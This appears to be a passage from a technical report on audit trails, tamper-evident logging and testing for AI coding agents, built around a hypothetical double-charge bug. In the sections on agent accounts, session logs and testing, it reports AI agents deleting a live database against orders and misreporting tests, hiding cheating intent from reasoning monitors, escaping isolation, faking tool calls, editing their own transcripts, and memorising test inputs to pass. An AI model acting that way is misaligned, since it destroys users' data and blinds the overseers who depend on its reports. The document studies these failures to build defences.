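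In October Levin proposed removing the AI-use label. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that about 10% of the 18,533 commits then in Linux 7.3 carried the label, and that developers believed actual AI use was much higher. Some contributors had never heard of the rule and others left the label out on purpose, so maintainers could infer nothing from its absence. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Pinchart still wanted clear expectations about AI use, even if some people would ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected restricting particular tools and argued that developers should be judged on whether they understand what they are doing.

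For a few days, news reports disagreed about whether the decision to drop the AI label was final. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) described the decision as made and certain to proceed, while Linuxiac cautioned that nobody had merged the change yet. By November, the section on the label was no longer in the published Linux kernel documentation. The ban on AI sign-off remains, as does the requirement to disclose what the AI system could not build, test or reproduce.

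The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which the October proposal did not change, still asks contributors to state which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected and how they tested the result. Contributors should include the prompts if a few produced most of the code, or a summary if the session was longer. Maintainers may reject a patch without detailed review if the submitter can't explain and defend it.

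The remaining disclosure may be harder to find later. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that developers agreed to move the information from the changelog, which stays with the code, to the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers read that email before deciding, but someone investigating a fault two years later starts from the code and would have to search the mailing-list archive for the email. LPAR complains that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily know whether AI-generated code introduced them. LPAR also fears that unmarked AI-generated code will make the kernel's open-source licence unenforceable in the United States, but concedes that the courts haven't settled the question.

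The kernel's label failed mainly because it depended on contributors to volunteer a fact that could count against them. Most practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey initially trust AI-written changes less, which gives submitters a reason not to disclose AI use. The kernel project also can't see what happens on its contributors' computers. A company can if it supplies the coding tools, has them write the record automatically, and refuses commits without one. So the kernel's difficulties are stronger evidence against voluntary labels than against recording in general. Layton's objection that nobody knew what the information was for applies to companies too.

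### Why the agent's own account is not enough

An audit trail has to be reliable when something has gone wrong, which is when an agent's account of what it did is least reliable. Asking the agent is still an easy way to fill in a record, and its summaries are fluent and often accurate.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and then told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked. By his account, the agent had also covered up earlier bugs with invented data and false reports about tests.

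When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked. A model produces such an explanation as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly, so nobody can tell from the words alone whether they describe what caused the deletion, though many news reports repeated them as a confession. Lemkin mainly wanted to know whether the data still existed, and this was settled using the database's own stored history.

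Models have improved a lot since then, but even an accurate summary can mislead by what it leaves out. If the payment agent had tried to reach the processor's real test system, failed, and fallen back on the stand-in, it could still have correctly reported in its summary that all tests passed. The kernel's requirement that AI systems state what they could not test is meant to prevent such omissions, though an instruction can't guarantee a complete account.

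An audit trail can include the reasoning an agent writes while working, but even this reasoning, though not written afterwards, may leave out the agent's intentions. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) describes an experiment in which a model was trained on coding tasks and penalised when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model went on cheating but learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning. The paper therefore advises developers against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. A company that buys access to a model usually can't check how the developer trained it, so it can't know how complete the reasoning in its logs is.

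Even the list of actions can be unreliable if it comes from the agent's side. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI models broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent review of the incident, which Kainan and Hershman summarise, found "tool-call spoofing", or faked tool calls, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Those agents were working on attack exercises, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary coding, but the finding shows that a transcript can contain actions that never took place as written.

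An audit trail should take each fact from the system that produced it. The test system can provide the tests that ran and their results, and the code platform can show who approved the change. The model provider's response identifies the model, and a proxy can record the tool calls. The trail should also include the agent's summary and reasoning, labeled as the agent's claims, because they are often the quickest way for a reader to understand the change. If the summary mentions only retry speed but the list of edits includes six unrelated files, a reviewer can see the mismatch without trusting either the agent or the engineer.

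### What change-control rules require

Many organisations must keep some record of software changes, regardless of who writes them. Most of the rules they follow predate coding agents and describe steps a change must go through.

In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 9 requires them to have documented procedures to ensure that they record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to their systems in a controlled way. A supplementary regulation from 2024 adds that the people who approve a change must be independent of those who request and implement it. DORA wouldn't normally apply to the online shop in the example, which is not a financial firm, but it could well apply to the card processor.

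SOC 2 is a type of audit report, not a law. An independent auditor assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and business customers often insist on seeing the report before they buy software. Criterion CC8.1 covers authorising, designing, documenting, testing, approving and implementing changes. Auditors typically pick a sample of changes and ask for evidence of each step.

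An auditor would probably pass the payment change, because it had a ticket, a successful test run, an approval from someone other than the submitter, and a staged release. The criterion doesn't require a record of the prompt, the model or the agent's actions. Neither DORA's Article 9 nor CC8.1 treats an AI-written change differently from any other, so a company can comply with both and still be unable to explain why the reference number moved. If independence is read strictly, a new question is whether an AI reviewer that shares a model with the coding agent is independent of it.

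The nuclear industry's standard, NQA-1 from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, is more detailed. It has around 150 requirements for software, which apply more strictly the more safety depends on the code. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), Bhave, Simon and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory worked out what the standard would mean for coding agents. They tested their rules on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion power plant.

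Bhave and colleagues require each commit to state how much AI contributed and how, and to link to a description of the change's purpose, design reasoning and expected impact. The repository, the shared store of the project's code, also holds a readable log of the AI sessions. Automatic checks reject a commit with incomplete information before any reviewer sees it. An independent human must review every change, and an AI reviewer cannot substitute. The human developer counts as the author and is fully accountable. Bhave and colleagues match each of these practices to specific clauses of NQA-1 and their laboratory's quality plan.

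NQA-1 requires documentation and independent verification, and Bhave and colleagues infer that session logs are a good way to provide them when an agent writes the code. They tried the rules on two new test cases, which compare the program's output with published experiments. They chose this favourable setting because a wrong answer shows up as a mismatch with known data, and they suggest extending the practices to other software later. A payment service has no published experiment to compare with, so it would depend more heavily on the written purpose and expected impact. If the payment engineer had been required to write down the expected impact of faster retries, the obvious next question would have been what happens when the first charge did go through.

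### Storage, secrets and surveillance

Full session logs are large but cheap to store. If the payment team makes 50 changes a day, and each takes three sessions that produce five megabytes of text apiece, the logs total 750 megabytes a day. That is under 190 gigabytes in a working year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. But one session's log is roughly 800,000 words, more than anyone will read for one change, so the logs are useful only if people can search them and jump from a line of code to the relevant moment.

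Agent Trace keeps its own records small by linking to the conversation. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post from one of the companies supporting the format, argues that prompts stored as comments would soon bury the code. Linking also helps keep personal and other sensitive information out of the trace records. But the conversation is then stored by its host, often the company that sells the agent. If that company deletes old conversations, or the customer changes supplier, the link stops working, perhaps while the code is still in use. An organisation that wants to investigate faults years later needs its own copy of the conversation.

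A log that keeps the results of tool calls stores whatever the agent saw, which can include passwords from a settings file or customer records from a database query. An agent investigating failed charges might well open a list of names, addresses and amounts. Software can search logs for known patterns, such as the format of an access key, and blank them out before storage, but it will miss secrets that look like ordinary text. Bhave and colleagues keep their logs in the repository, which suits an open scientific program whose developers work from published papers. If a payment company did the same, every developer with a copy of the code would also have any customer data in the logs, and permanently deleting anything from a git history is laborious.

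European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, but an audit trail is more useful the longer it lasts. One workable compromise is to set an expiry date for the full logs and keep a shorter record of the model, owner, edits and test results for as long as the code is in service.

The logs also record details about the engineers who use the agents, including when they started work, how often they got stuck, and the basic questions they would have been embarrassed to ask a colleague. Cognition lists "management-level dashboards" as one benefit of the traces, along with better tools for reviewing code. A manager could use the same data to see which parts of the system nobody understands or to rank staff by output. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees'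 conduct or performance.

Even where the law allows such monitoring, it can make the record unreliable. Kernel contributors left out a label that revealed only that they had used AI, and a session log reveals far more. Bhave and colleagues warn that prohibiting AI would lead people to use it secretly, and monitoring could have a similar effect. An engineer who expects a manager to read the logs can work out the change with a private chat assistant and paste in the finished code. The audit trail would then show the engineer writing 400 lines without help. A team can reduce that temptation by agreeing in advance that reviewers and incident investigators may open the logs, but nobody may use them in appraisals.

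## Protecting the record and tracing a failure through it

Once customers have paid twice, some people may want to alter the audit trail. An engineer could delete the log entry that shows the reference number moving, or an administrator could remove the whole session. Software can't stop someone with full control of a computer from changing its files, but it can make the change detectable later if some of the evidence is out of that person's reach.

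### Chaining the entries

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data of any length. The most common method, SHA-256, always produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character of the input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

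h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The table shows three entries from the payment agent's log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Hash after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wait before retry cut from 30 seconds to 2 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
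| 2 | Reference number now created inside the retry loop | b204 | 91fa |
| 3 | 212 tests passed | e85d | 3d60 |

If someone changes the second entry to "Retry loop tidied", its hash becomes 91fa, which doesn't match the stored b204. If they also overwrite b204 with 91fa, the third entry's hash becomes 3d60, because it depends on the second entry's hash, and the stored e85d no longer matches. To hide the edit, they would have to replace every hash from the second entry to the end.

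An operator who controls the log can change an entry and rebuild the chain, since an ordinary laptop can recompute a million hashes in seconds. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because if the third entry is removed, the first two still form a valid chain. The protection therefore depends on someone else holding the latest hash. Suppose the team sends that hash to an outside auditor every evening, and the most recent one sent is e85d. A rebuilt chain will end in a different hash, and a shortened one won't contain e85d. Someone could still change or delete entries written since then without being detected.

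Git already works this way. The commit number in the payment record, 4e1c9a7, is the start of a hash that covers the code, the commit message and the hash of the previous commit. Every developer with a copy of the repository has those hashes, so a rewritten history would not match their copies. A session log on a single server has no such copies to check against unless the company arranges them.

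In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at every position except the final entry. It detected none of the forks, in which an operator shows different readers two versions of the log, each valid on its own. Comparing the log with externally stored hashes detected every fork.

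### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

To check one entry against a deposited hash, an auditor has to work through the chain from that entry to the end. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The software hashes every entry, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until a single hash, the root, is left. The company deposits the root with a witness.

To prove that the 10:11 edit is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry, the hash of its neighbour, the hash of the neighbouring pair, and so on up the tree. The auditor combines them and checks that the result equals the deposited root. Each level halves the number of hashes, and 2^20 is slightly more than a million, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 agent actions.

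The proof contains only hashes of the other entries, so the auditor can't read them. Agent Flight Recorder also encrypts each entry under its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't derive the rest.

This structure also helps reconcile keeping evidence with deleting personal data. If the tree holds only hashes and the full text is stored elsewhere, a company can delete a customer's details and still verify the rest of the log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes replacing a deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps its position, its original hash and the reason for deletion. Readers can then see that a record is missing, but they have to take the stated reason on trust.

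### Signatures, timestamps and blockchains

The holder of a private key can digitally sign a piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that key. But whoever holds the private key can also sign a false record. AGTP-LOG, a draft posted at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), therefore gives the signing key to the platform that runs the log and keeps it from the agent.

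Keita and Homan (2026) apply the same separation to scientific computing in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. In their system, an independent service signs a record of each run, including failed and interrupted ones, so that a researcher can't run an experiment ten times and show only the best result. A software company could similarly register every agent session when it starts, so that abandoned sessions still leave a record. Neither approach can detect work done entirely outside the recorder.

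Signatures don't prove when someone signed, because the signer can set the clock back. A timestamp authority solves this by adding the current time to a hash of the log and signing both, without seeing the log itself. *Mandato* (2026), a system for authorising agent actions, has its Merkle roots timestamped this way and aims to use authorities accredited under EU law, whose timestamps carry a legal presumption of integrity. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) explains that such evidence shows a record existed in a particular form by a certain time. The record could still have been false when it was written.

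Some designs deposit the root on a public blockchain, a ledger maintained by many independent computers. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compared, only this one lets two organisations settle a dispute without agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. With a timestamp authority, or a public append-only log like those browsers use to check website certificates, both sides must accept its operator. The researchers compared these alternatives on paper and tested only their own design.

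The cost depends on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues used measured transactions on a test network to project the price of covering 100,000 events with one deposit per 100 events. It came to $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum. A blockchain stores only the hash, so if the company loses the log, the deposit proves that a log existed but can't restore it.

A blockchain would add little for the online shop. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. The shop and its card processor might argue over who pays for the refunds, but they already have a contract and could name a timestamp authority in it. Public blockchains make more sense when agents from companies with no prior relationship deal with each other.

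### What agent-log systems cost to run

If each of the payment team's 150 daily agent sessions produced 500 events, the team would log 75,000 events a day. Agent Flight Recorder typically added a delay of 48 microseconds per event and stored 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. A day's logging would take less than a minute of computing, including the slower step of sealing every hundredth event, and about 38 megabytes of storage, excluding the full contents of the actions.

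Logging is slower if the system waits until each record is safely on disk. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured a service that saves each record before it lets an agent use a tool. It could sustain 58.5 decisions a second for one customer organisation. An earlier prototype by Beshane, which Shaw describes, handled about 27,000 requests a second when it buffered its records and 242 when it saved each one first. Zhang's system, PunkGo, processed about 400 actions a second. The payment team's events average 2.6 a second over an eight-hour day, so even Shaw's system could handle more than twenty times that rate.

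These tests ran on single machines, mostly with artificial workloads. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real coding-agent sessions, but those contained just 38 events. The results suggest that computing overhead is not a good reason to leave logs unprotected. There is no published record of any of these systems being used to settle a real dispute.

Companies that want a common format have no finished standard to follow. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is a draft at the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif posted the first version in March 2026. By November the draft had reached revision 11 but was still an individual submission, which anyone may make and which carries no endorsement. Supporters of a broader effort have proposed a discussion session, and the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* sets aside 45 minutes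 on the agenda for a draft charter. According to Shaw, the effort had not become a working group by late November.

For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the August version of Sharif's draft requires two records of any action that moves money, one beforehand showing the authorisation and another afterwards showing the result. A record written only afterwards can't prove that anything checked the action first. The draft also bans raw inputs and outputs from the log, which stores their hashes instead. This protects privacy, but the trail would show only a hash of what the payment agent did at 10:11, so the team would have to keep the edit itself somewhere else.

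### Events that nobody logged

Hash chains and signatures protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries since they were written. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that integrity can't establish completeness, meaning that every event has an entry. The proof uses two imagined histories. In one, an agent takes two authorised actions. In the other, it takes the same two and an unauthorised third, which it leaves out of its log. The signed logs are identical, so examining them can't show which history occurred. An auditor needs a record that the agent and its operators don't write.

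Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log contains three emails with attachments and passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The gateway's record doesn't show whether the agent sent the fourth by another route, the log lost an entry, or a person used the account.

Most existing agent products lack such a second record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. In an experiment from the same project that Zhao cites, researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into harness records. The harness's hash chain flagged none of them, but a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Careful reading doesn't make up for the missing record, since the best of the human and AI examiners in *Hearsay* noticed only half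 of the alterations.

Records can also disappear without dishonesty. In Shaw's example, an agent issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. After the restart, the chain is shorter but still valid. Shaw reproduced this by letting the database confirm entries before saving them to disk. Over five crashes, it lost seven confirmed decisions, yet every chain passed verification. When the database saved entries before confirming them, Shaw found no missing decisions among 155,946 requests in 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault.

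Saving a record first creates a smaller problem, because the record shows that the system allowed an action that may never have happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests got no answer although the system had recorded a decision, and another 4,548 decisions arrived too late for the agent's software to use. The same uncertainty arises in the payment service when the processor doesn't answer. Both systems handle it by reusing a request's idempotency key when they repeat it.

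A company also has to decide what happens when the recorder is down. The system can fail closed, meaning the agent stops, or fail open, meaning the agent continues and leaves a marker for the gap. The product Shaw tested fails open by default. Tracekit, another system Shaw describes, allows a different choice for each class of tool. A payment team could let an agent keep reading files while the recorder is down but stop it from running commands.

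If no log is complete, a team can sometimes estimate how much is missing with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one log contains 80 of an agent's actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log contains 48 of the first log's 80 actions, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all the agent's actions, the agent took about 100 actions. The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

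This calculation assumes that the logs lose entries independently. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested a version of the method and found that, with two activity logs alone, its estimated range included the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of what the actions left behind raised this to 269. The researchers excluded another 23 runs because of data problems, and if those count as failures, the result falls short of their own standard of proof.

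### Recording from outside the agent

A recorder is most reliable in a place that the agent must pass through but can't change. For example, a gateway between the agent and its tools can write each request to storage that the agent has no password for. Brömme bases the argument for this separation on the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators later documented attempts by OpenAI's agents to edit or delete evidence in their own transcripts.

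Recorders can also run in the operating system. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) reviews Sysdig, Tracee and Tetragon, which collect events from the kernel, the part of the operating system that programs must go through to open a file or start another program. These tools can record activity that the harness omits, but not its purpose. One might show that a process wrote to the retry file at 10:11 without linking the write to the engineer's instruction.

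A single outside recorder can miss a whole category of actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) first considered recording the commands that coding agents typed into the shell, the text interface for running programs. This would have missed the agents' built-in tools for reading and editing files, which don't use the shell, so the study also recorded each agent's event stream. In the payment example, a shell recorder would have captured the test run but probably missed both edits that caused the fault.

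Each entry also needs enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from the action merely appearing in the log. If the log shows a database query but not its text or result, a reader can tell that a query ran but can't reconstruct it. An entry that reads "file edited" would not help anyone find the moved reference number.

### From the complaint to the approver

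When a customer reports a double charge, the team has to work backwards through records from several systems. One is the runtime log, which the payment service writes while handling real charges. It is separate from the agent's session log.

| Step | Record | What the team finds |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to charges | Card processor's records | Two successful charges two seconds apart, with different reference numbers |
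| Charges to running version | Runtime log | Version 8.14 of the service made both |
| Version to commit | Signed build record | 8.14 is the first version that contains commit 4e1c9a7 |
| Commit to session | Process statement | The agent session behind the commit, and its owner |
| Session to instruction | Session log | The 10:11 edit, and the 10:02 request for faster retries |
| Commit to approver | Code platform | The reviewer's name and the time of approval |

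The third step can take the longest. If the team releases once a day, version 8.14 might contain 50 changes, and someone has to work out which one altered the retries. The two-second gap between the charges is a clue because it matches the new waiting time. The team also needs to know what went into the version. A build record signed by the build system provides this, whereas a version built on someone's own laptop may not match any commit.

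A session log with hundreds of entries is faster to search if it has separate fields for tools, approvals and results. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs and looked for the one safety check that mattered. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. Because the researchers wrote both the failures and the questions, results from real incidents are likely to be less clear-cut.

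The trail ends with a named approver. According to Zhao, no log can ever record what that person understood, so the team will need to discuss afterwards why nobody thought about double charges.

The team can then follow the same links forwards. It can list all orders since the release of 8.14 that have two successful charges to find the other customers who need refunds, including those who never complained. It can also recheck the six neighbouring files that the agent edited in the same session.

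### When the running code leaves no log

The second step in the table works only if the payment service logs each attempt to charge a card. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared how coding agents and people handle the code that produces logs, using 4,550 pull requests from agents and 3,276 from people in the same open-source projects. In 58.4% of the projects, agents added, changed or removed logging less often than people did, and in the typical project the difference was about 16%. Agents also tended to make smaller changes, which may account for part of the gap.

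Where the logs are missing matters more for the payment fault. Agents mostly matched people in logging errors, but people put more logging inside loops than agents did in 32.5% of the projects, and inside conditions, such as "if the processor doesn't answer", in 28.6%. They also wrote more messages about normal operation in about a quarter of the projects. A double charge happens inside a retry loop and involves two successful payments, so a service that logs only errors would record a timeout at most.

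The agent's reorganisation could also make the runtime log misleading. Suppose the old code logged the reference number once, before the first attempt, and the agent kept that line where it was. The new code would then create a reference number for each attempt without logging it. The log would show one reference number per order, as before, and the team might spend a day looking for the fault in the processor.

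Asking the agent for better logs may not be enough. Of the 1,308 agent pull requests with visible instructions, only 61 had instructions about logging. Agents complied in 5 of 15 cases when the task description asked for better logging, and in 3 of 36 when a project's general instruction file asked for more, although some agents may never have received the file. The samples are small, and newer models may follow such instructions better. People also made 72.5% of the later repairs to logging that agents had written, usually without raising the problem in review.

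Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automatic checks that block code without the required logging. For the payment service, a check could reject any change to the charging code unless it logs the order number, reference number and software version for every attempt. The processor's records are a backup if that check fails. If the shop had compared its orders with the processor's list of charges every night, it could have found the first double charge during the staged release, when only about one customer a day was paying twice.

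## Stress-testing a change before and during release

A nightly comparison of orders and charges finds a double charge only after a customer has paid twice. Tests can catch the bug earlier, but coding agents increasingly write the tests as well as the code, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

The payment agent treated each attempt to charge a card as a new request. If it had written tests for its change, it might well have added one checking that a second attempt carries a new reference number. That test would pass while the fault was present and fail once somebody repaired it.

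### When one agent writes the code and the tests

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much less effective an AI model's tests are when it writes them after writing faulty code. They collected faulty solutions that five models had written for small Python tasks, then had the models write tests. Tests written in the same session, after the faulty code, caught 14% of the faults. Tests written in a new session, with only the task description, caught 25%. In related trials, asking a model that could see the code to reason step by step, or to check its own tests, did not make up the difference. Coverage, the share of code that the tests run, doesn't explain the difference, because both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the lines on average. The researchers had removed the easiest faults and used mostly small, cheap models, so both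 rates would probably be higher in everyday work.

Real bugs show the same pattern. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 318 methods (short units of code) from open-source Java projects, each with a real bug and a known fix. When models were given the buggy code, 2.98% of their tests exposed the bug, while 3.84% passed on the buggy version and failed on the repaired one. The researchers then had each model describe what the method should do and write tests from that description with the code hidden. The share of tests exposing the bug rose to 4.50%, and the share passing only on the buggy version fell to 2.69%. Adding the description without hiding the code helped much less.

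Stronger models may not solve this. In the same study, the models that wrote the most bug-finding tests when shown correct code also wrote the most bug-defending tests when shown faulty code. Perhaps models that follow code closely also follow its mistakes.

A fresh session helps most when the description contains the rule that the code breaks. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, compared two sets of instructions for a test-writing model on 18 small tasks. One was a short ticket plus advice to try invalid inputs and unusual cases, and the other added a full list of the rules. With the rules, the final code was correct 38 percentage points more often. Of 30 bugs examined more closely, tests written from the rules as a plain paragraph caught 27, while tests written from a careful plan without the rules caught 2. They deliberately left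 important rules out of the tickets, which favours a large effect, but the gap was even larger, 68 points, on six tasks whose rules came from published standards.

A new session working from the payment ticket might think of double charges, as an experienced engineer would, but the team couldn't rely on that. If the team wrote down the missing rule against double charges, every later test could check against it.

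Agents can also pass tests without completing the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of each feature separately, but not the hidden tests that combined those features, such as a database query using several commands at once. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed a large share of the hidden ones. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was smaller for stronger models and larger for longer programs. Among the worst tenth of results, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size was only a rough predictor.

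One agent asked to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The researchers count the whole gap as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. Some of it may instead be failure to make the parts work together, and the gap alone doesn't show how much. In both cases, a team relying on the visible tests would have accepted software that didn't work.

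A payment team could copy this design by keeping its double-charge tests in a repository the agent can't open and running them only on finished pull requests. The tests would lose some of their value if the agent received every failure message and kept revising until they passed.

### Whether a different model makes different mistakes

Tests written by another company's model may not be fully independent of the model that wrote the code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

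Different coding agents can make the same mistakes, as human programmers do. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program and found that their mistakes overlapped. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 versions produced with different agents, models and programming languages. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. They traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

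Combining versions still helped. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, but a majority vote among three failed on only 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the versions failed independently. When all the versions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain.

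A second model is therefore useful, but least so when the instructions leave something out, because every model works from the same instructions. The methods below rely on other independent checks, such as whether the code follows a written rule, crashes, or behaves like the old code.

### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a person or an agent writes a property, which is a rule that should hold for every valid input. A program then generates many inputs to try to find one that breaks the rule, whereas an ordinary test checks one example.

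For the payment change, the property is that no order may have two successful charges, and every order that the shop marks as paid must have one. The second condition is needed because code that never charged anybody would satisfy the first.

The team also needs a more realistic stand-in for the card processor. For each attempt, the testing program picks one of four behaviours at random:

- charge the card and confirm
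- refuse the charge
- charge the card and send no answer
- lose the request without charging

The stand-in keeps its own list of charges and, like the real processor, recognises a repeated reference number. After each simulated order, the test counts the successful charges. If it finds two, the testing program looks for the simplest case that still fails and reports it. Here that would be a single order with two attempts, in which the processor charges the card but sends no response, then charges it again on the second attempt.

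In live traffic, only one charge in a thousand takes the money but returns no response. In the simulation, this happens on a quarter of first attempts, and the second attempt then charges the card again half the time, so at least one order in eight shows the fault. The chance that none of 100 simulated orders would show it is less than one in 600,000.

The method fails if nobody states the right property, or if the stand-in can't behave as the real system does. The payment team's old stand-in never took money without returning a response, so even a million generated orders would have passed. A property can also be too strict. If the shop later let customers pay in two instalments, the test would report a correct order as a fault.

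Agents can suggest properties to test. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, infer properties from them, and write and run the tests. When a test failed, the agent judged whether the bug was real, then either revised the test or wrote a report. It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. One described a bug in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, which sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that should never produce them. The maintainers accepted a fix.

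The researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% worth reporting to maintainers. They drew the 50 from the top 80% as ranked by an AI model, so the share of valid bugs among all 984 is probably somewhat lower. Newer models would likely do better, but some of the errors came from uncertainty about what the developers wanted. For example, the agent reported that one object didn't behave like a Python dictionary, although its name suggested that it should. The maintainer had explained years earlier that it wasn't meant to.

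Haeri and Ghelichi's property-based test generator caught 28 of 30 bugs but also enforced requirements that weren't in the specification. Someone who knows the product should therefore confirm each property before it can block a change. This takes much less time than reading the code, since a page of one-line properties may cover a whole payment service.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing also generates inputs, but deliberately malformed ones. A fuzzer takes a few valid sample messages, changes them by flipping characters, cutting them short or repeating parts, and runs the program on each result. Many fuzzers keep the variants that reach new parts of the code and alter those further. The output is the inputs that made the program crash or hang.

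Testing for crashes doesn't require a written specification, because a crash is almost always a fault whatever the program is for. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, call this the implicit oracle. In testing, an oracle is whatever determines the correct result.

In the payment service, a fuzzer could imitate processor replies that stop halfway, contain a negative amount or name another customer's order. It might find a reply that crashes the service after the processor takes the money but before the service saves the result. The fuzzer would not report the moved reference number, because a double charge ends normally, with two valid confirmations. To catch it, the team would have to add a check to the test version of the service that crashes the program when one order is charged twice.

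A fuzzer that finds nothing may not have reached the code that matters. If the processor digitally signs its replies, almost any alteration makes the signature invalid, and the service rejects the message before the retry code sees it. A week of fuzzing would then test little besides the signature check. Teams usually turn off such checks in the test version. They should also look at which lines the fuzzer reached before relying on a clean result.

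### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a missing line or a "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". The tool then runs the tests on each mutant and records whether any test fails. Mutants stay in the test environment, unlike faults that teams plant in live systems.

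Some mutants behave exactly like the original. If a counter goes up by one from zero, a loop that continues while the counter is below three does the same as one that continues until it equals three. No test could tell them apart, so the score leaves out these equivalent mutants:

mutation score = detected mutants / all non-equivalent mutants

If a tool makes 60 mutants of the retry code and 10 of them are equivalent, 50 remain for the tests to detect. Detecting 40 of those gives a score of 40/50, or 80%. No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a person or a model has to judge the doubtful ones.

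The list of undetected mutants is often more useful than the score. If the team had tested mutants of the old code before the agent changed the payment service, one might have created the reference number inside the retry loop. The existing tests would all have passed, and the team would have learned that those tests couldn't detect this fault. A traditional tool might never have produced that mutant, because it makes small mechanical edits.

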